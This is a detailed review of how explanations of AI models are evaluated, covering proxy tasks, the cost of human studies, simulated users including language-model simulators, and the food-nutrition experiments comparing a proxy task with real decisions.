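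The criterion is also misleading in treating knowledge as a single quantity. Knowing the right answer is different from knowing what would count as a good reason, and people often have one without the other. Chen, Feng and colleagues chose incomes for their experiment because most people have ideas about what affects pay but can't know what a particular stranger earns. Loan applications have the same advantage with laypeople. Photographs of cats and horses don't, since everyone knows the answer. Which kind of knowledge participants should have depends on the research question:

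| Research question | What participants should know | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|
| Can people learn the model's rule from the explanation? | As little as possible about the subject | Invented data or anonymous features |
| Can people use the explanation to catch errors? | What a good reason looks like, but not the answer | Incomes or loans, with laypeople |
| Does the explanation help professionals to decide? | What the professionals know | Real cases, with professionals |
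| How does expertise change the effect? | Different amounts in different groups | A new subject, taught to half the participants at random |

For the middle two questions, measuring people's knowledge is safer than assuming it. In the income experiment, only 70 of the 136 people who saw the normal feature names held both beliefs the researchers had expected, even though these seem like common sense. A few questions at the start can reveal whether participants hold the expected beliefs. Researchers can also ask for a participant's own answer before showing the model's, as Wang and Yin did, and as Han and colleagues did. If the true answers are available, researchers can use these first answers to see how much each person knew, then check whether the explanation helped people who knew a lot, people who knew a little, or neither group.

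## Third criterion: ease of implementation, and the use of simulated users

According to the third criterion of Rong and colleagues, a proxy task should either be fairly simple to implement or already exist for another purpose. Chess, for example, already has rules and a scoring system. In one study in their survey, people played chess with the help of explanations, and the researchers measured how often they won.

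Ease of implementation mainly concerns the researcher's budget, and an easy task can still be a bad one. But a cheap task also lets a researcher recruit enough people to get a clear answer. The fraud experiments used real transactions and professional analysts, but they had only three analysts.

### What a human study costs

Experts are hard to recruit, so studies with them are small. Rong and colleagues mention one with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists. They also cite a review in which most studies of experts had five to ten participants. Studies with laypeople are larger. About 55% of the studies in the survey showed each person only one condition, such as one type of explanation. These usually had at least 30 participants in total, and the largest had 1,250 across five conditions. About 30% showed every condition to every participant, which takes fewer people.

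Thirty people are rarely enough to compare several explanations. With ten people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, it needs about 64 people per group. A study of three explanation types under two time limits has six groups, so it would need about 384 people.

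Paying participants may be a small part of what it takes to run a study with people. For *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim paid 340 online participants £7.00 each for about 51 minutes, £2,380 in total. They also held sessions with 24 students beforehand, built an interface with sliders and tutorials, and wrote comprehension questions, which screened out another 300 recruits. Much of this work, like ethics approval, takes about as long for 30 participants as for 300.

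Pay matters more when there are many things to explain. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) describes an earlier study that tested whether people could tell what 767 units (small parts of a network) in vision networks respond to. That study cost at least $12,000, or about $16 per unit. At that rate, testing the 70 million units that the paper scores automatically would have cost over $1 billion.

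Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers often have people evaluate only a small subset of written explanations because annotators' time is expensive. Rong and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, simulated evaluation, in which a program replaces the human participant.

### Programs that learn from explanations

One kind of simulated user is a model that learns from explanations. The researcher trains two copies of a small model to imitate the target model. Both copies train on the same inputs and the target model's outputs, but only one also sees explanations. Neither sees explanations in the final test.

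benefit of the explanations = accuracy of the copy trained with them − accuracy of the copy trained without them

Accuracy here means agreement with the target model, as in forward simulation. The test contains no explanations, so the explanations can't give away the answers. Hong and Roth used this method and found that training on step-by-step reasoning helped a smaller model, while training on influential sentences did not. They didn't give people the same test, so their result doesn't show whether people would learn from the same explanations.

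Results can also differ from one simulated user to another. Pruthi and colleagues (2021) trained models in this way and found that attention weights, which show how strongly a language model links parts of a text, were the most helpful explanation. In *ALMANACS* (2023), Mills, Su and colleagues described attention weights to GPT-4 in words and found that they didn't help it predict other models' answers. The tasks were different, but a researcher who had tried only one of these simulated users would have missed the other result.

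SimEvals, which Valerie Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, provides the explanation during the test as well. A neural network receives the information a participant would see and learns to answer the study's question. If it does badly on new cases, the explanation probably lacks the information the task requires. Good results are harder to interpret, because a network may rely on a pattern that no person would notice.

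Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that SimEvals matched human decisions reasonably well, even though its training used no human answers. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) point out an apparent conflict with a human study by Hase and Bansal. LIME did best for counterfactual simulation in SimEvals, whereas the human participants did best with prototypes. But the human study was too small to settle this, because the margins of error were larger than the gap between the two methods.

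### Testing properties instead of methods

If LIME beats another method in a study, the result doesn't tell a researcher why, or whether LIME will also win on the next task. Nofshin and colleagues therefore built a system called XAIsim2real that compares properties of explanations. It has six components:

1. The properties to compare.
2. The task.
3. The simulated user.
4. The AI function that needs explaining.
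5. A method for producing explanations with each property.
6. A study with real people to check the results.

They applied it to feature attributions. In the definitions below, f is the AI function, x is an input and w is the list of weights that explains the output for x.

- A sparse explanation has few non-zero weights.
- A faithful explanation can reproduce the AI's outputs. If the output is a number, the error is the average of (f(x′) − w·x′)² over inputs x′ close to x.
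- A robust explanation changes little between similar inputs. Its error is the largest value of ‖w − w′‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖, where x′ is a similar input and w′ is the explanation for it.

Faithfulness and robustness can conflict. Suppose a lending model's approval score generally rises with income but has many small dips. For an applicant in one of the dips, the faithful explanation is that more income lowers the score, but the robust explanation is the general trend, that more income raises it.

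The simulated user was a decision tree with at most two levels. It learned each task from ten examples, about as many as a person can study in one sitting, and received numbers rounded to one significant figure. To imitate somebody in a hurry, a second version used only the two largest weights when adding up the features' effects. The best explanation depended on the task:

| Task | Question | Best explanation in the simulation |
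|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | Did the AI use a feature that it should not use? | Faithful |
| Counterfactual simulation | Will the output rise or fall if one feature changes? | Robust |
| Forward simulation | What will the AI decide? | Faithful or sparse |
| Forward simulation in a hurry | What will the AI decide? | Sparse |

A compliance officer checking whether a lending model uses gender needs to see even a tiny weight on it, which a sparse explanation may leave out. The general trend is more useful to an applicant who wonders whether a higher income would help. This fits the survey by Liao and colleagues, in which people wanted different qualities from explanations for different uses, but the measure here was performance, not opinion.

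### How well the simulation predicted people

Nofshin and colleagues then recruited 287 people online to do the same tasks, presented as medical decisions about aliens so that nobody had prior knowledge. Only 156 passed the comprehension tests. With four versions of the tasks and four types of explanation, this left a median of ten people per condition (range 7 to 13). Each person studied ten examples and answered 30 questions.

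The simulation had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations, and seven were statistically significant in the human results. All three predictions about forbidden features held, as did four of the nine about counterfactual and forward simulation without time pressure. None of the five predictions about time pressure held. Nofshin and colleagues found the time-pressure pattern only among people who scored in the top half of their condition, though they describe it as confirmed with real users.

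In that top half, 13 of the 17 differences were significant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each group had only about five people. Selecting people by their scores also makes the scores in each group more alike, so a chance difference can more easily look significant.

The ten predictions that failed in the full sample don't prove the simulation wrong either, since groups of ten can easily miss a real difference. It is encouraging that no pair of explanations clearly reversed the predicted order, but the statistical tests were one-sided and so weren't designed to detect reversals. The researchers had also chosen conditions, and many of the test questions, that produced clear differences in the simulation, so the simulation might match human results less well on a task that wasn't chosen this way.

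The participants' written strategies show how people differed from the decision tree. Some of those who saw robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out rules from the examples, perhaps because the explanations never changed. The simulation had predicted that robust explanations would do well, but not for this reason. A simulated user can also underestimate how well people will do. On the forbidden-feature task, people did better than the tree. They tended to assume that any nonzero weight meant the AI had used the feature, while the tree had learned a higher cutoff from its ten examples.

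### A model of memory and effort

Bin Rawshan and colleagues tried to represent how people reason. They had 24 students think aloud while predicting a model's outputs from an explanation. Each student worked with both weights to multiply by the features and a decision tree. Most of their reasoning fell into seven strategies. For example, some students roughly multiplied and added the numbers, while others just noted which features looked high and whether those features counted for or against the outcome. When they had to change an input to get a different output, some repeated a change they had made before.

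Their program, CoXAM, contains all seven strategies. It also has a model of memory in which a fact becomes harder to recall if it has not come up often or recently. CoXAM selects a strategy by weighing its accuracy against the time it takes:

value = probability of a correct answer − γ × expected time

A high γ represents a person who cares more about speed. On a task about wine quality, CoXAM preferred following the decision tree, which took 9.1 seconds, to judging by high and low features, which was slightly more accurate but took 11.1 seconds.

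The 340 online participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Across 12 combinations of dataset, type of explanation and whether the explanation was visible, CoXAM's forward simulation accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For counterfactual simulation, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 points.

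However, the researchers obtained these figures by tuning CoXAM's settings to each participant's answers and then comparing its accuracy with that of the same participants. The close match shows that CoXAM can describe how these people performed, but not that it could have predicted the results before the study.

CoXAM is more useful for explaining results. On the mushroom data, people given rules were right 78.7% of the time when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they had to remember it. For people given weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. In CoXAM, following a tree from memory requires recalling several features and cutoffs in the right order, whereas a general sense of which features matter is less affected by forgetting. A designer could use this to predict that rules will be a poor choice for loan officers who see the explanation only in training.

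Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses, which researchers then test on people. They don't intend it to replace human studies. CoXAM is also not especially easy to extend, because a new type of explanation may require another round of observing how people reason.

### Language models as participants

A language model can read almost any explanation that can be put into words, so researchers don't have to build a new simulated user for each task. Mills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict how two smaller language models would answer yes/no questions on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring. For each question, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the smaller model's answers, with or without explanations.

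They avoided questions with objectively correct answers. On a calculus test, a general calculus lesson could help GPT-4 predict a competent model's answers even if the lesson contained nothing about that model. They also checked that GPT-4 predicted better when it received explanations known to be correct. Without this check, they couldn't have told whether a failure was due to GPT-4 or to the explanations.

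None of the four explanation methods consistently helped. For one of the smaller models, the average error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them, where 0 is a perfect prediction. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. Mills and colleagues report that GPT-4's results broadly agreed with human evaluations but differed in some cases, and they recommend using their benchmark in addition to human studies.

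Using language models as simulated users can also make explanations look more useful to people than they are. In Hong and Roth's January study, language models gained far more from GPT-4's explanations than people did. The models and the people had different rules about guessing, but that probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

ConSim, a 2025 method by Antonin Poché, Fanny Jourdan and others, uses a language model as a simulated user to evaluate concept-based explanations of text classifiers. The language model reads a description of the classification task and 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations. It then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, so knowing the true answers gives no advantage.

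ConSim's rankings of explanation methods were consistent across datasets, classifiers and simulators. That is a useful check, but it shows only that the simulators agreed with each other, and they may share the same faults.

### Simulators that already know the task

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues reported two such faults in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They repeated the ConSim experiments with new classifiers, six datasets and four language models as simulators, and added feature attributions and written rationales to the concept-based explanations. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before. But explanations made little difference when the simulator could see the names of the classes, such as "dentist" or "surgeon". Three of the four simulators showed small gains on average, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse.

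The researchers suspected that the simulators were mostly classifying the texts themselves. In one condition, a simulator received only the task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations, and still scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70% when the classifier is wrong on half the items, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matches every correct output. It can do this without any information about the classifier if the same texts are hard for both, so balancing the items doesn't fully solve the problem of prior knowledge.

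Other results fit this suspicion:

- Simulators made mostly the same predictions with and without explanations. On film reviews from IMDB, their answers matched the true labels nearly 100% of the time.
- Very different explanations led to the same score. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Simulators averaged 71.2% with both.
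- Explanations helped most on a dataset with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did worse on their own.
- Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even where it would disagree, generally lowered its score.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations. Some of the explanations may have contained little that was useful.

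ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" to keep simulators from relying on prior knowledge. A simulator then has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can help by revealing what a label means, even if it shows nothing about how the classifier works.

To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues added a deliberately empty explanation whose only concept was the class the classifier had output, such as "surgeon". This is redundant when the simulator sees the real class names, but when the labels are anonymous, the simulator can learn from it that Class_0 means surgeon. This explanation beat every real concept method in all the anonymous conditions. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because words such as "scalpel" could reveal the class just as well.

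They make five recommendations for this kind of test:

- Include extra cases that the classifier gets wrong.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the label, to see whether the real ones can beat it.
- Use several language models, report the results for each and favour the better models.
- Run the test enough times for stable results, and report the size of effects as well as their significance.
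- Use tasks that are new or difficult enough that a language model can't solve them from what it already knows.

The advice to favour better language models makes sense if weak ones misread the prompt. But a stronger model may also have more knowledge of the task and retain far more of the examples than a person could, which would make it a worse substitute for a layperson. Poché and colleagues tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning, so their results don't show whether larger models use the same shortcuts. Nofshin and colleagues raise a related concern, that language models have hidden assumptions about memory and learning. Researchers can at least see and change those assumptions if they use a small decision tree instead.

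### A score that closely matched people

Zimmermann and colleagues found much closer agreement between automated and human results. In their task, a person sees images that activate a unit in a vision network strongly and images that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images will activate it more. Someone who notices that the strongly activating images all contain wheels, for example, should pick the new image with a wheel.

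The program replaces the person with a measure of how similar two images are. For each new image q, it calculates:

d(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the weakly activating images

The probability of a correct choice increases with the gap between d for the correct image and d for the other one. The machine interpretability score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of new images.

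The score's correlation with human results was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. The human scores were noisy, with about 30 people per unit, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect score could have reached a correlation of only about 0.82.

The researchers also tested predictions made in advance. In each of two networks, they used the score to select the 42 units that should be easiest for people and the 42 that should be hardest. Then 236 new participants did the task. They did best on high-scoring units, worst on low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen ones. This is stronger evidence than CoXAM's correlation of 0.91, because the researchers calculated the scores before collecting the human answers.

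The task probably suits automation unusually well. It depends mostly on seeing which images look alike, and the similarity measure had already been trained on human judgments of image similarity. The researchers also used 5% of the units with human results to calibrate the score. A loan officer deciding whether missing credit history justifies a refusal has a quite different task, and no comparable collection of human judgments may exist for it. The result also concerns what single units respond to, so it doesn't show that people understand how a whole network reaches a decision.

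### Screening explanations before a human study

Simulated users are most useful for deciding what to test on people. XAIsim2real started with 18 combinations of task, AI function and simulated user, each with four types of explanation. Testing all 72 groups with just ten people each would have taken about 1,300 recruits, given how many people failed the comprehension tests. The simulation reduced this to 16 groups and 287 recruits.

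Researchers could spend some of the savings on larger groups. A study of one task with four types of explanation and 64 people per group needs 256 people who pass the comprehension tests, which means recruiting about 470. Nofshin and colleagues paid $12 an hour for a session of about 18 minutes. At that rate, paying 470 people would cost roughly $1,700 before bonuses and platform fees.

A poor result in simulation is a reason to drop an explanation only if the simulated user can do the task. Mills and colleagues' check with correct explanations is a good way to test this, and trying a second kind of simulated user guards against quirks such as the decision tree's cutoff. A good result is a reason to test the explanation on people, but it isn't evidence that they will understand it. In both XAIsim2real and the CoXAM study, nearly half the recruits failed questions about the basics before they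 reached the main task. Of the 156 who passed in XAIsim2real, 15 said they had no strategy, and others misread or ignored the explanations.

The human study should also include a few explanations that did badly in simulation. Zimmermann and colleagues did the equivalent when they tested the units with the lowest scores. If researchers test only the explanations that a program ranks highly, they can find out that some don't work, but they won't discover that the program rejected explanations that would have helped people.

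## Fourth criterion: links to existing work

Rong and colleagues' last criterion is that a good proxy task "has connections to existing work". They don't say what kind of connection they mean or why it would help. A researcher could cite an earlier study, borrow its dataset or repeat its whole procedure, but only repeating the procedure makes the results directly comparable.

### What a shared task makes possible

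Suppose five teams each measure how much an explanation improves forward simulation, with a margin of error of ±10 percentage points. None of the teams could reliably detect a gain of six points. Combining the five estimates would reduce the margin to about ±4.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish a gain of six points from zero. But pooling works only if the teams measured the same thing. If some participants saw explanations of the test cases and others didn't, the average would have no clear meaning.

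Reusing a task also lets a researcher fix its flaws. Kaur and colleagues asked 11 people to look for problems in a dataset with the help of two explanation tools, and four of them mentioned a problem with missing values. The study had no comparison without explanations and didn't test the tools separately. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), the paper that introduced SimEvals, Chen, Johnson and colleagues recreated the same error by replacing the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age. They asked 80 online workers, in four groups of 20, whether a dataset contained it. Accuracy was 67.4% with SHAP and 64.4% with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature. It was 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% with the model's predictions alone. So SHAP and the GAM did help people detect the error, which the earlier study could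 only suggest.

A link to earlier work can also mislead if the tasks don't match. Chen and colleagues checked their simulated users' forward simulation against Hase and Bansal's human results, so they didn't need a new study. But the human figures they list (81.9% with LIME, 75.8% with Anchor and 70.7% without explanations) match Hase and Bansal's combined results for forward and counterfactual tests on the income data. In the forward tests alone, LIME's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. The simulated users also saw explanations of the cases they had to predict, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately avoided in their study. LIME came first either way, but the human evidence for that ranking is weaker than the comparison suggests.

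Other researchers need to know a study's procedure to repeat it. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists common gaps in published studies, such as missing information about participants' familiarity with AI, unclear procedures and unspecified measures. Besides describing their work, Sixt and colleagues released their images, network, tutorial videos and the study itself. They estimated that repeating both of their studies would cost about £2,500, half of what they had spent, and testing one explanation against the baseline about £1,400.

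### LIME or prototypes?

Weak links to existing work can lead to conflicts like the one Nofshin and colleagues pointed out, over whether LIME or prototypes work better for counterfactual simulation. Chen and colleagues tested 80 online workers on this task as well, so the conflict isn't only between a simulation and people. Their accuracy was 69.4% with LIME, 45.7% with GAM, 41.4% with SHAP and 48.6% without an explanation. In Hase and Bansal's study, prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points and LIME by 5.3.

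The two teams used the same name for rather different tasks:

| | Hase and Bansal | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What will the model predict for an edited input? | Will the model's output rise if one feature rises? |
| Participants | 32 trained undergraduates | 80 online workers |
| Comparison | The same people before and after explanations | Separate groups |
| Methods | LIME, Anchor, prototypes, decision boundary, composite | LIME, SHAP, GAM |

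Chen and colleagues' question suits LIME unusually well. LIME estimates how the output changes as a feature changes, so the sign of a weight nearly gives the answer. SHAP instead measures how much the feature's current value contributed to the output. If an applicant has very little debt, SHAP may show debt counting in favour of approval, even though more debt would count against it. Someone who reads the SHAP weight as the direction of the effect will then get the question wrong.

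Hase and Bansal's edits could change several words or features at once. LIME showed weights for only five features and none for a replacement word in a film review. A similar known case may be more useful for such edits, because people can judge whether the edited review still resembles it.

Chen and colleagues didn't test prototypes, so their study doesn't show whether LIME would have outperformed prototypes. Hase and Bansal tested both, but the 4.3-point gap between them had a margin of error of about ±14 points if the two estimates are independent. The prototype method also has its own neural network, so people who saw prototypes were apparently predicting a different model from people who saw LIME. One model may have been easier to predict.

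Only LIME appears in both studies, and even its results don't clearly conflict. It raised accuracy by 20.8 points in one study and 5.3 in the other, a difference of 15.5 points with a margin of error of about ±17. A fair test would give both kinds of explanation for the same model, with the same questions. It would also need roughly twelve times as many responses as Hase and Bansal collected, or over 2,000 per method, to cut their margin of error from ±14 to ±4 points. Even then, it might not find a single best kind of explanation, since the best one in Nofshin and colleagues' simulations depended on the task.

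### Three questions about the same aliens

Planning the comparison in advance is a better way to learn whether results carry over from one task to another. A group at Harvard and Google did this in two papers. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested one task, and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) added two more.

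In both studies, participants read rules that an AI had supposedly learned about aliens. In one version the rules recommended food, and in the other they recommended medicine. The two versions had the same logical structure, and nobody could know beforehand what an alien likes to eat. For each alien, participants saw a few observations, such as the weather or a symptom, and the rules. The 2019 study asked three kinds of question:

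- Simulation: what should the system recommend?
- Verification: does this recommendation fit the rules?
- Counterfactual: if one observation changes, does the answer to the verification question change?

The 2018 study asked only verification questions. Both teams varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each rule's output, how often conditions were repeated and the number of new concepts. A new concept might be "windy", defined in one rule as "coughing or checking the news" and then used in later rules. The alternative was to write out the full condition each time.

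The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. Where a change has two figures, they are for the food and medicine versions, with the lower figure first.

| Change to the rules | 2018, verification only | 2019, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in the output | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
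| Concepts left unnamed | −15.3 to −11.8 | −13.0 to −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down in both studies and, unexpectedly, naming the concepts slowed people down even more. The effect of length was less consistent. Going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in 2018 but only 8 to 9 in 2019, when the effect was statistically significant in just one of the two versions. The 2019 paper's text and table are inconsistent about which one. Repetition had no significant effect in 2019. Readers can compare the studies only because the group kept the aliens, rules and measures nearly the same.

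Lage and colleagues report that more complex rules slowed people down in a similar way on all three tasks. Difficulty ratings mostly rose with response time, although online workers may dislike slow questions because they earn less per hour on them. No change to the rules significantly affected accuracy in the 2019 study, probably because participants had been told to put accuracy first and took longer over hard questions. In the 2018 study, accuracy in the medical version fell as rules got longer but rose with the number of new concepts.

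Counterfactual questions took people 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions and led to more mistakes. A researcher who compared times across tasks could easily mistake a harder question for a worse explanation.

The evidence that the trends held across tasks is weaker than the evidence that they held across food and medicine. To compare food and medicine, Lage and colleagues counted 21 effects that were significant in at least one version. For 19 of these, the confidence intervals for both versions indicated an effect in the same direction, and the other two were inconclusive. To compare tasks, they relied on the graphs. Their regressions allowed some tasks to be slower than others but estimated a single effect of complexity across all three, so they couldn't show whether, for example, extra lines mattered more for counterfactual questions. The analysis also covered only 367 of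 900 recruits, mostly because others failed the practice questions.

The tasks were likely to agree to some extent. Lage and colleagues suspect that people answered verification and counterfactual questions by first working out what the system would recommend, which is the simulation task. The rules also always contained the full answer, unlike most explanations of a neural network. Hase and Bansal compared explanations that contain different information, and their tasks seemed to disagree because prototypes helped with counterfactual simulation but not with forward simulation. So conclusions about how to write a set of rules may carry over between tasks more easily than conclusions about which method to use. Neither alien study included a real task for comparison, and Lage and colleagues leave for future work how their tasks relate to jobs such as finding a model's errors.

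### Reusable designs from Dagstuhl

In spring 2025, 20 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to develop study designs that others could reuse. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports the results. Talks at the meeting showed the need for such designs. Nava Tintarev said that explainable AI has few replication studies, and Timo Speith had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating it in 160 publications, many of them overlapping or duplicated under different names.

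The participants defined a much shorter list of criteria, including perceived and actual understanding, fidelity, stability, trust and reliance. They then considered which ones matter for which use, and outlined a study for each:

| Use | What to measure | Outline study |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | Accuracy of expert and model together, and of the model after retraining | Medical experts correct a tumour classifier |
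| Auditing a model | Actual understanding, trust, and the fidelity, stability and coverage of explanations | Applicants, managers and watchdogs assess a hiring system |
| Supporting a decision | Quality of decisions and appropriate reliance | Nurses choose which patient gets an intensive care bed |

Most of these matches make sense. An auditor doesn't need to make faster decisions with the model, so team performance is irrelevant. Trust is a stranger choice for auditing, because a good explanation of an unfair hiring system should reduce it.

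The intensive care study is the most complete of the three. Nurses first choose a patient on their own, then see the AI's ranking and choose again. One group gets no explanation, one gets counterfactuals, and one gets feature attributions that show why the AI ranked one patient above another. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers report results separately for the cases where it is wrong. Afterwards, the nurses may also do a proxy task, in which they predict the AI's ranking of new patients.

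Stumpf and colleagues mark this last part as optional, but it may be the most valuable, because it would measure prediction and decisions in the same people. As written, it has a flaw that Hase and Bansal had already described. The nurses would see an explanation of the ranking they have to predict, and an explanation of why patient A came before patient B reveals the answer. The report cites Hase and Bansal's paper only in its discussion of fidelity.

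None of the designs is ready to use. The intensive care study doesn't specify the number of decisions. The hiring study has six versions of the interface, but the text gives only one of the two factors that distinguish them. The study also lists actual understanding as a measure, although the task is to look at the interface and fill in a questionnaire. Other teams would have to fill these gaps, and if they did so differently, their results would again be hard to compare.

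### When a familiar task is the wrong one

Researchers may reuse a task because it is convenient, and each reuse makes it look more established. Chen and colleagues and Nofshin and colleagues both complain that studies also often test the best-known explanation methods, with little reason to expect them to help. Dozens of studies can use the same task and get closely matching results without showing anything about real use. Rong and colleagues warn, alongside their four criteria, that even widely accepted proxy tasks may not predict how people perform in actual decisions.

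The fourth criterion can therefore conflict with the first. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) criticises studies that ask online workers to do things they never otherwise do, such as deciding on college admissions. People with no stake in a task tend to put in less effort, so they may not behave like real users. A researcher who copies such a study can compare results with it more easily, but the new study will have the same problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues would prefer researchers to state a falsifiable claim and test it with people in the intended setting. Few papers include human studies, so there may be no earlier task worth copying for a new kind of explanation or an unusual job.

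A researcher can often make a task more realistic and keep the link to earlier work by running the old version alongside the new one. The fraud researchers made all their changes at once, but with more analysts they could have randomly assigned some to the original task, some to the same task with a realistic fraud rate, and some to a version that also allowed escalation. The first group would show whether the old result held up, and the other two would show how each change affected it.

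## The nutrition experiments that compared a proxy task with a real decision

Running a proxy task alongside a decision task can also show whether the proxy predicts what happens when people make decisions. Buçinca and colleagues did this in 2020 with photographs of food. Most people who predicted an AI's answers preferred one of two kinds of explanation, while most people who made decisions with the AI's help preferred the other.

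### The same meals, two questions

Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients in each meal. In the proxy task, participants saw the meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, they saw the AI's answer and an explanation but not the true fat content, and made the same judgment themselves.

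There were two kinds of explanation:

- An example-based explanation showed four other plates that the AI categorised as similar. Participants had to work out for themselves what the plates had in common.
- An ingredient-based explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, such as nuts, cream cheese and cake.

The AI was wrong about six of the 24 meals. For example, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, and churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. An attentive participant could spot such mistakes because the explanation included the wrong ingredients or the wrong sort of plate.

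Everyone who saw explanations got 12 meals with each kind of explanation, in random order, and each set of 12 included three of the AI's errors. After excluding people who failed simple questions, such as what colour the sky is, the researchers had 183 online participants in the proxy task and 102 in the decision task. Of the 102, 65 saw advice with explanations, 19 saw advice alone and 18 had no AI.

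### Trust and preference reversed

| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Decision: examples | Decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy on all meals | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

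Both gaps in the trust scores were small but statistically significant (p = 0.02 in the proxy task and p = 0.01 in the decision task). Buçinca and colleagues tested each gap separately, which doesn't show that the gaps differ from each other. But their published statistics imply that the gap shifted by 0.39 points between the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.62, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

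They also report repeating both experiments with an almost identical setup and getting the same main results in terms of significance. This is reassuring, but they mention it in a single sentence without figures, so readers can't tell whether the gaps were the same size the second time.

People in the proxy group chose which AI they would rather work with if they had to evaluate the fat content of meals, which is almost exactly what the decision group did. They were in effect predicting the decision group's preference, and 62% of them picked the AI that most of the decision group liked less.

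### Accuracy did not reverse

Overall accuracy was about the same with both kinds of explanation in both tasks. In the decision task, the kind of explanation mattered only when the AI was wrong, when people gave the right answer 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredients (p = 0.01). The 95% confidence interval for this gap is wide, about 4 to 26 percentage points, because each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation.

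Accuracy on these meals also means something different in each task. Participants were right in the proxy task if they predicted the AI's mistake and in the decision task if they rejected it, so the 40% and the 63% in the table can't be compared directly.

A researcher who had run only the proxy task would have found equal accuracy and a preference for examples, and would probably have chosen examples. That would have been a good choice for the decision task, where examples helped people catch more of the AI's errors and did not significantly reduce accuracy when the AI was right (78%, against 81% for ingredients). The proxy ratings did not predict which explanation people would prefer in the decision task, but they happened to favour the one that led to better decisions. Ratings from the decision task favoured ingredients, even though people missed more errors with them. Buçinca and colleagues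 take this as a separate warning against using trust and preference in place of performance.

The advantage of examples may not be specific to food. Chen, Liao and colleagues had 26 people predict strangers' incomes or professions with an AI's advice. Accuracy was about 71% with examples in both tasks, compared with 61% and 64% with feature weights. Examples also protected people better from wrong advice. But unlike the nutrition examples, these let people see where the AI had gone wrong before, because they showed both its prediction and the true answer for each similar case.

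Neither kind of explanation did much harm in the nutrition experiment compared with having no AI at all. People without an AI were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, so the 48% accuracy when the AI was wrong was no worse than working alone. Examples seem to have helped even when the advice was wrong, perhaps because anyone who notices the AI's mistake on a yes/no question has a good clue to the right answer.

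Participants were right 68% of the time with the AI's advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. Following the AI every time would have given 75%. The reported p-value of 0.02 for the gain from explanations is probably too low, because the test seems to have treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent.

### Forced attention as the explanation

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention. In their account, people in a proxy task have to study the explanation because they can't predict the AI's answer without it. People making a decision already have the AI's answer, and because thinking takes effort, many will accept it without reading the explanation.

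The proxy group found ingredients more demanding. They rated the mental demand of understanding the AI at 2.94 out of 5 with ingredients and 2.79 with examples, and 61% said ingredients required more thinking. According to Buçinca and colleagues, people who had to make this effort came to prefer the easier explanation. People in the decision task could avoid the effort by following the AI's advice, which would explain why they missed more errors with ingredients. They may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI.

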